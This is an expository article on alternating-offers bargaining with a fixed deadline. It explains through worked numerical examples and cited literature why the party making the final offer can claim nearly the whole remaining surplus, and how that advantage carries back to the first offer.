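# The last-mover advantage in alternating-offers bargaining with a deadline

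## The bargaining game, its deadline and the terms needed

Alternating-offers bargaining is a model in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Two parties take turns proposing how to divide something of value. If one party accepts the other's proposal, the deal goes through. If it refuses, it makes the next proposal. Some versions have a last round, which both parties know about from the start, and if they have not agreed by the end of it, both get nothing. The party who makes the offer in that round has an advantage, in theory a very large one, because the other party gets nothing by refusing.

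The game models only a few essential features of bargaining. In their lecture notes *Modeling Bargaining*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2005) describe bargaining as a mixture of common interest and conflict. Both parties want a deal, but more than one deal would suit them both, and they disagree about which to choose. Any deal requires the consent of both.

### The rules, with 100 to divide

Suppose Ben would sell a bicycle for anything above 200 dollars and Anna would pay anything up to 300. Any price in between makes both better off, and the price they agree on divides a total gain of 100 dollars, called the pie, between them. They have three rounds to agree, each consisting of one offer and the reply to it.

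In round 1 Anna is the proposer and makes an offer, and Ben is the responder and must accept or reject it right away. If he accepts, the game ends and they divide the pie as Anna proposed. If he rejects the offer, he cannot accept it later, and the roles switch, so in round 2 Ben proposes and Anna responds. Neither is bound by what they said before, so Anna can ask for 60 in round 1 and for nearly everything in round 3 if the game gets that far.

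A payoff is worth less to both parties the later they receive it. The discount factor δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a payoff's value that remains after a delay of one round. Here δ is 0.8 for both parties, so the 100 is worth 80 if they agree one round late and 64 if they agree two rounds late.

| Round | Proposer | Responder | Pie if they agree in this round | If the responder refuses |
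|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | Ben | 100 | Ben proposes in round 2 |
| 2 | Ben | Anna | 80 | Anna proposes in round 3 |
| 3 | Anna | Ben | 64 | Both get nothing |

The shrinking can be interpreted in two ways. The pie may actually get smaller, as when a perishable cargo rots in port while its owners argue. Or the same 100 dollars may remain available, but the parties are impatient and value money later less than money now. The arithmetic is the same in both cases as long as both parties have the same δ. A higher δ means more patience, and δ = 1 means that delay causes no loss.

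If the two are not equally patient, each discounts future payoffs at a different rate, so a single shrinking pie cannot represent the effect of delay on both. With a discount factor of 0.9 for Anna and 0.8 for Ben, an even split in round 2 has a round 1 value of 45 to her and 40 to him.

The horizon, T, is the number of rounds before the negotiation ends without a deal. Here T is 3. A party's walk-away payoff is what it gets if there is no deal, which is zero for both parties in the basic game.

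The last mover is the party who makes the final offer, even though the other party then accepts or rejects it. Osborne and Rubinstein use the term in this sense when they write that whoever has the last move "wins the pie". In the three-round game, Anna is the last mover, and Ben responds to her offer in round 3. In a two-round game, Ben is the last mover, although Anna still makes the first offer. With alternating offers, the party who makes the first offer also makes the last one only if the number of rounds, T, is odd. The one-round version is the ultimatum game, in which Anna makes a single offer and both parties get nothing if Ben refuses it.

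Two conventions hold throughout. First, x(t) is the share of round t's pie that the proposer of that round keeps, so the responder gets 1 − x(t). Who the proposer is changes from round to round: x(1) is a share for Anna and x(2) a share for Ben. Second, examples with a shrinking pie use first-round money, meaning what a sum is worth as seen from round 1. An agreement in round t then pays

- the proposer: x(t) × δ^(t−1) × 100
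- the responder: (1 − x(t)) × δ^(t−1) × 100

If Ben proposes to keep three quarters of the pie in round 2 and Anna accepts, x(2) is 0.75, Ben gets 60 and Anna gets 20. These amounts are already discounted for delay, so they can be compared directly with the amounts from round 1. A share, however, has to be multiplied by δ to convert it to a share of the previous round's pie. Three quarters of the second pie is worth only 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent, of the first.

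### What the parties know and care about

Anna and Ben both know the size of the pie, the horizon, both discount factors and whose turn it is, and each knows that the other knows this. Each wants only to get as much as possible, as soon as possible.

That last assumption is stronger than it looks. In all of Osborne and Rubinstein's models, as they point out, the players care about the outcome, and perhaps about when it comes, but not about the offers and refusals that led to it. Ben does not mind that Anna opened with an insulting offer, and he takes no pleasure in punishing her for it. Real people do mind, a point also made in the same notes, and much of the experimental work on this game studies how much they mind.

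The procedure is also far more rigid than a real negotiation, where people interrupt each other, make two offers at once or go quiet for a week. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) acknowledge in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that such concrete procedures are rare in practice. They ask what two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill will agree on under a clear procedure, and leave aside what a fair agreement would be and how someone might become a better bargainer.

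### Which threats count

In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan. Ben's strategy specifies what he would accept in round 1, what he would offer in round 2 after each offer Anna might have made, and what he would accept in round 3. The plan includes rounds the parties may never reach, which matters because what Ben accepts in round 1 depends on what he thinks would happen if he refused.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither party can gain by changing only its own strategy. In this game, almost any outcome is possible in a Nash equilibrium, so the concept does little to predict the result.

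Suppose that in every round, whoever proposes suggests 60 percent for Anna and 40 percent for Ben, and each accepts that share or better and refuses anything less. If both follow these plans, they agree at once. If Anna asks for more, Ben refuses, and the most she can then get is 60 percent of a smaller pie. Ben cannot gain by changing his plan either, for the same reason, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The same reasoning holds for plans that give Anna 1 percent and Ben 99. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, uses this construction to show that any division can be a Nash equilibrium when the game has no deadline. The construction also works with a deadline.

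The problem is Ben's threat to refuse anything under 40. Suppose Anna offers him 35 in round 1. If he refuses, as his plan requires, he will get 40 percent of the second pie of 80, which is 32. If he wants money, he will take the 35. Anna can work this out too, so she has no reason to fear the threat. The plans only looked stable because Anna never offers less than 40 while both follow them, so Ben's threat is never tested.

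Subgame perfect equilibrium, introduced by the game theorist Reinhard Selten, closes this gap by ruling out equilibria that rest on threats a party would not carry out. A subgame is what remains of the game from some point onward. A pair of strategies is subgame perfect if the strategies are best replies to each other in every subgame, including those the parties never expect to reach.

The game gives players no way to make a bluff binding, so it does not describe negotiators who can. If Anna could commit herself to holding out for 60, Ben could do no better than take 40, and the same would be true of any other figure she committed to. Binmore and colleagues accept this logic but follow the economist Thomas Schelling in doubting that bargainers can often make such commitments. A player may announce that an offer is final, they write, but the opponent can dismiss this as "mere bombast" unless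 sticking to it would really be in the player's interest.

The test depends on a party's continuation value, which is what that party expects to get, valued now, if the current offer fails. Suppose, for illustration, that if Ben refuses in round 1, both expect to settle in round 2 on terms worth 30 to Ben and 50 to Anna, valued now. These are their continuation values in round 1, so Ben should accept 31 and refuse 29. The two values add up to 80, but there is 100 to divide now, so an immediate agreement saves 20 that delay would destroy. Since Ben will settle for about 30, Anna can keep nearly all of that 20 because she makes the offer.

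The 30 depends on what each party could get by refusing in round 2, which in turn depends on round 3. After a refusal in round 3, the continuation value is the walk-away payoff, which is given. Backward induction starts from this payoff. One works out the last decision first, uses the result to work out the decision before it, and continues back to the opening offer. A deadline makes the method possible because it supplies a last decision to start from.

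The outcome also depends on the parties taking turns and on how impatient they are. Osborne and Rubinstein consider a game with no deadline in which only one party ever makes offers. If neither party is impatient, every division of the pie can come out of a subgame perfect equilibrium, so the sole proposer is not guaranteed any share. If both parties are even slightly impatient, the sole proposer gets the entire pie, even when the proposer is the more impatient of the two. Binmore and colleagues leave one-sided models out of their survey because, they say, giving one side all the power does not fit well with what people ordinarily mean by bargaining.

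### Where the model came from

*Bargaining and markets* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1990) traces the formal theory of bargaining to the mathematician John Nash in the early 1950s. Before Nash, economists tended to think that the amount to be divided and the parties' wishes could not settle who got what, and that the rest depended on an unexplained "bargaining ability". According to Binmore and colleagues, Nash instead made the outcome depend on the parties' attitudes to risk and on what happened if they disagreed. The line of theory that took this approach furthest does not model offers or counter-offers.

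In *Bargaining theory*, Ingolf Ståhl (1972), working in Stockholm, asked whether simple assumptions about rational behaviour are enough to determine what two parties will agree on. The question lay behind three practical problems: how many shares a company should pay for each share of a firm it is buying, how two corporations might divide a market, and how taxes on profits or wages affect talks between employers and unions. Ståhl built a general model for a computer to solve and a special one that a person could solve by a simple procedure. The special model gave a unique answer provided the parties' profits from an agreement met certain conditions.

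Ståhl assumed a limited list of possible agreements, and he solved games with a fixed last round by backward induction. He also studied games without a fixed end. Binmore and colleagues explain that in these games he assumed the parties' attitudes to delay changed over time so that a "critical period" would arrive, when one party would rather give in than go on, whatever might happen next. The backward calculation could start from that period. Later writers associate Ståhl most with the fixed deadline. In *Ståhl's bargaining model* (1992), for instance, a coin toss decides who proposes in each round, but a refusal in the last round still leaves both parties with zero.

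Ariel Rubinstein's "Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model" (1982) removes the deadline. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, which can be cut at any point, and they can continue for as long as they like. Their attitude to delay never changes, so a player who would trade a certain share today for a slightly larger one next round would make the same trade a hundred rounds later. Under that assumption no round can become critical, and backward induction has no final round to start from. Rubinstein used a different argument to show that exactly one division is subgame perfect when each player has a constant discount factor. If the players instead lose a fixed amount for each round of delay, a first proposer who loses less per round than the other player takes the whole pie.

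The two models also differ on whether money comes in cents. *Alternating Bid Bargaining with a Smallest Money Unit* (van Damme, Selten and Winter, 1989) adds a smallest coin to Rubinstein's game. If two people bargain over 50,000 dollars, with one round a minute and interest at 10 percent a year, a minute's delay on the full sum costs less than a cent. A proposer who wants a larger share has to ask for at least one cent more, which is more than the other party loses by refusing and waiting. The demand therefore fails, and any division of the 50,000 dollars can be a subgame perfect equilibrium.

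Binmore and colleagues were aware of the problem that a smallest coin poses for Rubinstein's result, but thought the result stands because in most applications people perceive amounts of money more finely than tiny costs of delay. Van Damme and colleagues replied, in effect, that the coin and the minute's interest are both negligible and that a theory should include both or neither. That seems a fair criticism of the game without a deadline, at least when offers follow each other very quickly, but it applies much less to the game with a deadline. Van Damme and colleagues note that if the number of rounds is fixed and the rounds are short enough, every subgame perfect equilibrium gives almost the whole pie to the party with the right to make the final offer, whether or not there is a smallest coin.

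## Solving the last round: why the final proposer can take almost everything

If Anna and Ben reach round 3 without a deal, they are left with an ultimatum game. Neither can recover the value already lost to delay, so only the remaining pie matters. We can treat that pie as 100 coins, whatever a coin is worth by then.

### Ben's reply and Anna's offer

Backward induction begins with Ben's reply, because that is the last decision in the game. If Anna offers him 30 coins, he gets 30 by accepting and nothing by refusing, so he does better to accept. The same is true of any positive offer, even a single coin. If she offers zero, he gets nothing either way, so accepting and refusing are both best replies.

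That leaves Ben two plans: accept every offer, or accept every offer except zero. Any other plan has him reject some offer of at least one coin and get nothing.

Anna can work this out too. If she expects Ben to accept everything, she offers zero and keeps 100. If she expects him to refuse zero, she offers one coin and keeps 99, since offering zero would lose her the 99. Osborne (2004) solves the game by the same two steps in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*. Osborne's answers to its exercises list these two equilibria as the only subgame perfect ones when money comes in whole cents.

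Both equilibria are in pure strategies, meaning that neither party chooses at random. Suppose Ben instead accepted an offer of zero with probability p. Anna would expect 100p coins from offering nothing and get 99 for certain from offering one, so she would offer the coin unless p was at least 0.99. Either way, she would expect at least 99 coins.

### The other Nash equilibria

As in the longer game, any division of the pie can be a Nash equilibrium here, because Ben can plan to refuse anything less than his share. For example, if Anna plans to offer 40 coins and Ben plans to refuse anything under 40, neither gains by changing plans.

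One Nash equilibrium even ends without a deal. Anna offers zero, and Ben refuses every offer, including all 100 coins. Anna cannot gain by offering more, because he would refuse that too, and Ben cannot gain by accepting zero.

These plans are subgame perfect only if Ben would actually refuse 39 coins when Anna offered them. In round 1, a responder who refuses a low offer gets another round, even if waiting reduces what he can gain. In the last round, Ben would get nothing by refusing, so he would accept. Anna can therefore ignore his threat, and no equilibrium that gives Ben more than one coin is subgame perfect.

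In theory, the right to refuse therefore gains Ben at most one coin. Osborne compares the ultimatum game with the dictator game, in which the responder must take whatever the proposer leaves. A proposer who cares only about money offers zero there as well.

### What "almost" means

One coin in 100 is a small concession, but its size depends on how finely the parties can divide the pie.

| Number of equal units in the pie | Anna's share if Ben accepts zero | Anna's share if Ben refuses zero |
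|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 10 | 100% | 90% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99.99% |

The top row is one of Osborne's exercises, in which two people must allocate two identical objects that cannot be divided. The proposer can keep both, give both away or suggest one each. The game has nine Nash equilibria, but only two are subgame perfect. In one, the responder accepts any offer and the proposer keeps both objects. In the other, the responder rejects an offer of nothing, so they take one each. Two people who care only about their own gain can therefore reach an equal split if the smallest possible concession is half the total.

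If money is perfectly divisible, the second column of shares has no counterpart. Suppose Ben accepts every positive amount and refuses zero. Whatever positive amount Anna offers, she would do better to offer half of it, but if she offers zero, he refuses. She has no best offer, for the same reason that there is no smallest number above zero. Osborne (2018), in the *ECO2030* lectures, gives a simpler example of the same problem, in which a single player picks any number from 0 up to but not including 1 and receives that number as a payoff, so a better choice always exists.

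Each party must be making a best reply in equilibrium, so no equilibrium can include a plan by Ben to refuse an offer of exactly zero. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium left, Anna offers nothing and Ben accepts, so her share is x(T) = 1. In the bicycle example, Anna would take the whole round 3 pie, which is worth 64 in first-round money.

Ben has no positive reason to accept an offer of nothing. The model has him accept because no equilibrium exists if he breaks the tie by refusing. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2011), which analyses bargaining between software agents, lets the proposer in a one-round game keep 100 percent, but adds in a footnote that in practice the offer would have to be just enough to make the other side accept. The difference matters little. As the coin shrinks, the two equilibria of the game with coins converge, and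 in the limit both give the last mover the whole pie.

### What the last mover's power rests on

The argument needs four conditions:

1. A refusal really ends the negotiation.
2. Ben cannot talk Anna into going on after he has refused.
3. Ben cares only about how much money he gets.
4. Both of them know all this.

If Ben can reject Anna's offer and make a counteroffer that she must accept or reject, he becomes the last mover. Osborne (2018) analyzes this game in *ECO2030*, in a later lecture in the same series. If delay does not reduce the value of the pie, Ben gets all of it in every subgame perfect equilibrium, whatever Anna offers at the start. If Ben's discount factor is 0.8, Anna has to offer him 80 of the 100 coins at the start and keeps 20, whereas she would keep all 100 if he could not make a counteroffer.

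Refusing also does not end the matter if the two will trade again. Osborne points out that people who deal with each other repeatedly can gain by punishing a very low offer and building a reputation for not accepting such offers. Ben would then weigh one coin today against better offers next month. If he has another buyer, refusing leaves him with a positive payoff, and he will reject any offer below it.

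The condition that Ben cannot persuade Anna to change her offer matters most when nothing external enforces the deadline. Anna may merely have declared that this is her last offer. If Ben refuses, the 100 coins are still there, and both would be better off sharing them than leaving. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes this as bargainers' normal predicament. Each side would take less rather than have no agreement, each can retreat, and each knows this about the other. Anna's "take it or leave it" is then no more believable than Ben's promise to refuse.

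If Anna makes the next offer and that round really is the last, Ben has gained at most a coin, because he faces the same choice again a little later. If Ben can get her to hear a proposal of his own instead, he becomes the last mover. If neither can tell when the offers will stop, backward induction has no final round to start from.

With a real deadline, Anna avoids this trouble. Schelling uses a term from accident law, "the last clear chance", for the final opportunity to prevent a mutual loss, and argues that a bargainer gains by leaving that chance to the other side. In one of his examples, a legislature attaches a rider to a bill at the end of its session and goes home, so the President must accept the rider or lose the bill. A negotiator can do something similar by sending an offer by messenger and staying too far away for a reply to arrive before the deadline.

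The condition that Ben cares only about money can fail without changing the method. Osborne considers players who dislike unequal shares. Each player's payoff is the money received, minus β times the gap between the two amounts, where β measures how strong the dislike is. If Ben's β is 0.5 and Anna offers 25, the gap is 50, and his payoff from accepting is 25 − 0.5 × 50, or zero. He therefore refuses anything below 25. In general, the smallest share of the pie he will accept is

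β / (1 + 2β)

The smallest share Ben will accept is a third of the pie if his β is 1 and 40 percent if it is 2. It stays below half however large his β is. Anna offers exactly this share, so the last mover's advantage shrinks but survives. The advantage disappears if Anna's own β is above 0.5. Each coin she gives Ben narrows the gap between them by two coins, and she then values the narrower gap more than the coin, so she offers half.

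Ben's feelings help him only because his refusal also destroys Anna's share. In the impunity game, another of Osborne's variants, a responder who refuses loses his share, but the proposer keeps what she asked for. Here Ben accepts any positive offer of up to half the pie, however much he dislikes inequality, because refusing would only widen the gap. If Anna's β is below 0.5, she offers him nothing.

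In these games Anna knows Ben's β, so she never makes an offer that he turns down. Real responders do refuse low final offers, and to model this Osborne has to drop the condition that both parties know everything relevant. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Ben will refuse anything under 40, and that otherwise he will take a single coin. Offering 40 gives her a sure 60. Offering one coin gives her a 70 percent chance of 99, or 69.3 on average, so she offers one coin, and the deal fails three times in ten. If the chance that Ben is stubborn rises above about 39 percent, she does better to offer 40. A reputation for stubbornness can therefore get Ben a larger offer even if he would have accepted one coin.

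Ben only has to know that refusing ends the game, and he needs no view about Anna's motives. Anna has to know what Ben wants and what he believes about the deadline, because her advantage depends on his knowing that this round is the last. If he wrongly expects a chance to counteroffer, and his discount factor is 0.8, he will refuse any offer under 80, and both will leave with nothing. Players in longer games need to know more than this, which is one reason to trust the calculation more in the last round than in earlier ones.

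The four conditions also take the size of the pie as given. Suppose the bicycle needs work before Ben can sell it. A quick repair would cost him 5 and create a pie of 60, and a full overhaul would cost him 10 and create a pie of 100. If Anna then makes the only offer, she takes the whole pie and Ben loses what he spent, so he chooses the quick repair. Both would do better if he overhauled the bicycle and Anna paid him 20 of the 100, but once the work is done she has no reason to pay him. Economists call this the holdup problem. Osborne adds that it can arise even when the final split is less lopsided. If the two split every pie evenly, Ben would get only 20 of the extra 40 from the overhaul, so he would skip it whenever it cost him over 20 more than the quick repair.

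### Could Ben bind himself to refuse?

The obvious objection is that Ben could tell Anna, before she makes her offer, that he will refuse anything under 40.

Merely announcing that he will refuse a low offer fails for the same reason as an empty threat in round 1. When Anna offers the responder one coin, he still has to choose between a coin and nothing. Schelling observes that someone who makes a threat like this has no incentive to carry it out, before the event or after. The threat works only if the responder can change his own incentives in a way that Anna can see, so that refusing really would be his better choice.

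Osborne gives an example of why giving up an option can help. A challenger is deciding whether to enter an incumbent's market. If the challenger stays out, the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can share the market and get 1, or fight and get 0. The incumbent prefers sharing to fighting, so the challenger enters and the incumbent gets 1. If the incumbent had no option to share, the challenger would stay out and the incumbent would get 2.

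Schelling describes several ways for a bargainer to do this deliberately. The cleanest is a legally binding bet. A buyer who values a house at $20,000 bets a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. At any price above $16,000, he would gain less than $4,000 from the house, so the forfeit would turn the purchase into a loss. A seller who sees the contract can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

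Ben could do the same by promising a friend, Clara, 50 coins if he ever accepts less than 40. Accepting 39 would leave him 11 coins down, so he would refuse it, and Anna's best offer becomes 40. A forfeit makes his refusal believable only for offers smaller than the forfeit. If he had promised Clara only 20, he would still accept 25, since he would be 5 coins ahead. With a large enough forfeit he could hold out for 99, and Anna would take the one remaining coin, provided she too cares only about money. Schelling allows that an enraged seller might withhold the house out of spite.

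Anna can get around the bet by going to Clara. If Anna gives in and offers 40, Ben collects and Clara gets nothing. Anna can therefore offer Clara two coins to release Ben from the bet, and tell her that otherwise she will pay Ben the 40. Clara should accept. Schelling's remedy is to bet with so many people, or with someone so hard to reach, that buying the release costs too much. The deadline helps Ben because Anna must find Clara and strike a deal with her before the last round ends.

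Ben could also send someone else to negotiate. Schelling imagines a buyer's agent whose board has authorised a price of at most 16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. The agent may want to compromise but has no power to. This works only if the seller can see that the instructions are fixed. An agent can also have incentives of its own. An insurance company threatens a lawsuit more convincingly than a private driver because it has to consider future accidents.

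That last example rests on reputation, which many bargainers can pledge without a contract. If Ben sells bicycles every week and his customers talk to each other, taking one coin from Anna may cost him 39 on the next sale. His threat to refuse her is then credible. This works only if other buyers hear about the price, so Anna may insist on secrecy. She can also make the price harder to judge, for instance by paying partly in something that other buyers cannot value, so that Ben can accept without visibly backing down.

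Some demands are easier to commit to than others. Schelling doubts that anyone could commit convincingly to a wage of $2.07½, because there is no reason to hold out there rather than a few cents lower. Commitments to round numbers or principles are more convincing. If so, Ben would be more believable insisting on half than on 37 coins.

Ben's commitment works only if he makes it before Anna's offer and she knows about it. Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding, so the first person to say them about a figure wins. Ben's commitment is in effect an earlier move in the game, one that leaves Anna with the last clear chance to reach a deal. But Anna may be binding herself at the same moment, and formal models of commitment treat this contest as a game of its own. If she swears to offer no more than 10 and he swears to accept no less than 40 before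 either learns of the other's oath, there is no sale. A party who cannot receive messages has an advantage in this contest, because they cannot learn of the other's commitment in time to be deterred from making their own. If Anna switches off her phone before Ben makes his bet, and he knows that she has, the bet can no longer influence her offer and can only cost him money.

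## Carrying the last round's payoff back to the first offer

In round 3 Anna would take the whole pie, worth 64 in first-round money, so she will refuse anything under 64 in round 2. The pie is worth 80 in round 2, so Ben can keep at most 16. He will therefore accept 16 in round 1. Anna offers him 16 and keeps 84, and the game ends with her first offer.

### The procedure

The same calculation works for any number of rounds. It uses x(t), the share of round t's pie that its proposer keeps.

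1. Count the rounds to find out who proposes in round T: the party who opened if T is odd, the other party if T is even.
2. Set x(T) = 1, because the last mover keeps the whole remaining pie.
3. Go back to round T − 1 and work out what waiting is worth to the responder. This party would propose in round T and keep x(T) of that round's pie. Valued one round earlier, that is δ × x(T), where δ is the responder's own discount factor.
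4. Let the proposer offer exactly that and keep the rest, so that x(T − 1) = 1 − δ × x(T).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each earlier round until the calculation reaches x(1), the share that the first proposer keeps.

In one line, the rule for every round before the last is

x(t) = 1 − δ(responder at t) × x(t+1)

The proposer has no reason to offer more than δ × x(t+1), because the responder would accept that. Offering less is worse, because the responder refuses, becomes the next proposer, and leaves the original proposer with 1 − x(t+1) of a smaller pie. If both have the same δ, a proposer who provokes a refusal loses exactly 1 − δ of the current pie, the amount the delay destroys. In round 1 of the bicycle negotiation, a refusal would leave Anna with 64 instead of 84.

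### From two rounds to five

Now suppose there is 100 to divide over at most five rounds, both parties have a discount factor of 0.9, and Anna proposes in rounds 1, 3 and 5. The table runs from the last round to the first, in the order of the calculation, and gives all amounts in first-round money.

| Round | Proposer | Pie | Share the proposer keeps | Anna gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
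| 5 | Anna | 65.61 | 1 | 65.61 | 0 |
| 4 | Ben | 72.90 | 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.10 | 65.61 | 7.29 |
| 3 | Anna | 81.00 | 1 − 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.91 | 73.71 | 7.29 |
| 2 | Ben | 90.00 | 1 − 0.9 × 0.91 = 0.181 | 73.71 | 16.29 |
| 1 | Anna | 100.00 | 1 − 0.9 × 0.181 = 0.8371 | 83.71 | 16.29 |

In each round, the responder gets what they would get one round later, and the proposer keeps the rest. In round 3, for example, Anna offers Ben 7.29 because he could get 7.29 in round 4 by refusing.

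The proposer's share depends only on how many rounds remain, so the same column also gives the first proposer's share in shorter games. If Anna opens a four-round game, she keeps 0.181, just as Ben does when he proposes with four rounds remaining in the five-round game.

| Rounds allowed | Last mover | Anna, who opens, keeps | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Ben | 0.10 | 0.90 |
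| 3 | Anna | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 4 | Ben | 0.181 | 0.819 |
| 5 | Anna | 0.837 | 0.163 |

Anna's share swings because each extra round changes who makes the last offer. The proposer has to offer the responder as much as the responder can expect from waiting for the next round. With one round remaining, the proposer keeps everything. The proposer therefore keeps very little with two rounds remaining, and has to offer very little with three remaining. Going from three rounds to four reduces Anna's share by about 73 of the 100.

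The last mover's share is much steadier and never falls below 0.8 in the table, whether the last mover is Anna or Ben. It is slightly higher with three rounds than with two, because in a three-round game the last mover also makes the first offer and so keeps the 10 saved by agreeing in round 1. Anna's share swings less as the number of rounds increases.

### One formula for any number of rounds

Substituting each round's share into the one before turns the recursion into a single sum. With three rounds, x(2) = 1 − δ and x(1) = 1 − δ × x(2), so x(1) = 1 − δ + δ². Every further round adds the next power of δ, with alternating signs:

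x(1) = 1 − δ + δ² − δ³ + ... + (−δ)^(T−1)

Fatima and colleagues give the first offer in this form for software agents with a deadline. To shorten it, multiply both sides by δ:

δ × x(1) = δ − δ² + δ³ − ... − (−δ)^T

Adding the two lines cancels everything except the 1 at the start and the power of δ at the end, so (1 + δ) × x(1) = 1 − (−δ)^T, and

x(1) = (1 − (−δ)^T) / (1 + δ)

If T is odd, (−δ)^T is negative and the numerator equals 1 + δ^T. If T is even, the numerator equals 1 − δ^T. With δ = 0.9, three rounds give 1.729 / 1.9 = 0.91 and four rounds give 0.3439 / 1.9 = 0.181, which match the table.

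Teaching notes often cover only odd or only even numbers of rounds. University of Waterloo's *Finite Horizon Bilateral Bargaining (Stahl)* covers odd horizons, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a chapter on negotiation, covers even ones. The MIT proof uses induction rather than summing the series. It checks the formula for two rounds, then shows that if the formula holds for some even number of rounds, it also holds when two more are added at the start. With δ = 0.9, Anna gets 0.10 in a two-round game. If two rounds are added at the start, Ben, proposing in the new round 2, has to leave her 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09 and keeps 0.91. Anna, proposing in the new round 1, has to leave him 0.9 × 0.91 = 0.819 and keeps 0.181.

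The deadline's effect is a separate term in the formula. Without a deadline, the opener would get the Rubinstein share, 1/(1 + δ), which is 0.526 here. The deadline adds δ^T/(1 + δ) to this if T is odd and subtracts the same amount if T is even. Anna therefore gains 0.384 from the deadline with three rounds and loses 0.345 with four.

### Pies that shrink unevenly

The pie does not have to shrink at a constant rate. Let p1, p2 and so on up to pT be the pies in each round, all in first-round money. The proposer in round T gets pT. One round earlier the responder has to receive pT, so the proposer gets p(T−1) − pT. One round before that, the proposer has to pay this amount, and so gets p(T−2) − p(T−1) + pT. By round 1, the first proposer gets

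p1 − p2 + p3 − ... ± pT

with a plus before pT if T is odd and a minus if T is even. For the bicycle, that is 100 − 80 + 64 = 84.

Mao (2015), in *Subgame Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model with Deterministic Procedures*, repeats Avner Shaked and John Sutton's interpretation of this sum, in which each party gets the total value that refusals would destroy in the rounds when that party proposes. In the bicycle negotiation, a refusal would destroy 20 in round 1 and the remaining 64 in round 3. Anna proposes in both rounds, so she gets 84. A refusal in round 2, when Ben proposes, would destroy 16, so he gets 16.

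On this view, the last mover does well because a refusal in the last round destroys the entire remaining pie, while a refusal in any earlier round destroys only part of it. If little of the pie remains by the last round, the last offer is worth little. Suppose the pie is 100 in the first round, 95 in the second and 40 in the third. Anna makes the first and last offers but gets only 100 − 95 + 40 = 45. Ben gets 55 because he makes the second offer, when a refusal would shrink the pie from 95 to 40.

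The interpretation also covers negotiations in which the parties do not take strict turns. In one of Mao's examples, one party, here called Anna, proposes in rounds 1, 2 and 6, and the other, Ben, proposes in rounds 3 to 5. If δ is 0.9, refusals in rounds 1 and 2 would shrink the pie from 100 to 81, and a refusal in round 6 would destroy the last 59.05, so Anna gets 19 + 59.05 = 78.05. Ben gets the 21.95 that refusals in rounds 3 to 5 would destroy.

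MIT OpenCourseWare applies the same reasoning to a lawsuit, where delay costs a fixed amount per day. Suppose a judge would award the plaintiff 100, going to court would cost each side 20, and each day of talks costs each side 1. They have four days to settle. The plaintiff makes the first offer and the defendant makes the last one.

- On day 4, the plaintiff would be left with 80 after a trial, so the defendant offers 80.
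- On day 3, the defendant would rather pay 81 than pay 80 a day later and a lawyer for the extra day, so the plaintiff asks for 81.
- On day 2, the plaintiff would accept 80 for the same reason, and the defendant offers 80.
- On day 1, the plaintiff asks for 81 and the defendant pays it.

If the defendant opens instead, the plaintiff makes the last offer and can ask for 120, the full cost to the defendant of losing in court. Working back to day 1 gives a settlement of 119, so the order of offers moves the price by 38. A day's delay costs the two sides 2 in total, but going to court costs them 40, and whoever makes the last offer gains the whole 40 saved by settling.

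The alternating sum assumes that the pie never grows. Suppose the pies are 50, 100 and 40. In round 2 Ben would keep 60 and Anna would get 40, and no division of 50 in round 1 can give both of them as much, so they would wait for round 2. The formula wrongly gives Anna 50 − 100 + 40 = −10. Binmore and colleagues describe a geometric version of the backward calculation that handles much more general pies, including ones that the two parties value differently, but it also requires the pie to shrink over time.

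### Unequal patience

If the parties discount at different rates, the same future sum is worth a different amount today to each of them, so it is safer to calculate in shares. Each step uses the discount factor of the responder, who decides whether to wait. Suppose Anna's discount factor is 0.9, Ben's is 0.5, and they have three rounds.

- Round 3: Anna proposes and keeps everything, so x(3) = 1.
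- Round 2: Ben proposes and Anna responds, so x(2) = 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.10.
- Round 1: Anna proposes and Ben responds, so x(1) = 1 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.95.

With only two rounds, Ben makes the last offer. He would keep the whole pie in round 2, but waiting a round halves its value to him, so Anna offers him 0.5 and keeps 0.5. Her own patience makes no difference, because she would get nothing in round 2 however patient she was.

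In a lecture on bargaining, Ozdaglar (2005), in *6.972*, gives formulas for longer games. Let δ1 be the discount factor of the party who opens and δ2 that of the other party. Over an even number of rounds, 2k, the opener gets

(1 − δ2) × (1 − (δ1δ2)^k) / (1 − δ1δ2)

and over 2k + 1 rounds the opener gets (δ1δ2)^k more. With k = 1, the first formula reduces to 1 − δ2, which is 0.5 for Anna. The third round adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and brings her to 0.95. If Anna were the impatient one, with 0.5 to Ben's 0.9, she would keep only 0.55 over three rounds and 0.10 over two.

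### Why the parties agree at once

Whenever delay causes a loss and the pie does not grow, the responder accepts the first offer in the calculated outcome, because settling later would waste something the proposer could keep by offering a deal now.

Suppose both discount factors are 0.9, and Anna and Ben's plans lead to a refusal in round 1 and a deal in round 2 that gives Ben 60 percent. In round 1, that deal is worth 54 to Ben and 36 to Anna. Anna could offer him 55 immediately and keep 45. Both would be better off, so plans that lead to the refusal cannot be an equilibrium. Mao proves this for any two discount factors below 1 and any fixed order of proposers. The amount saved by settling now always lies between the fraction one party loses by waiting a round and the fraction the other loses, so if both lose something, the proposer can always gain.

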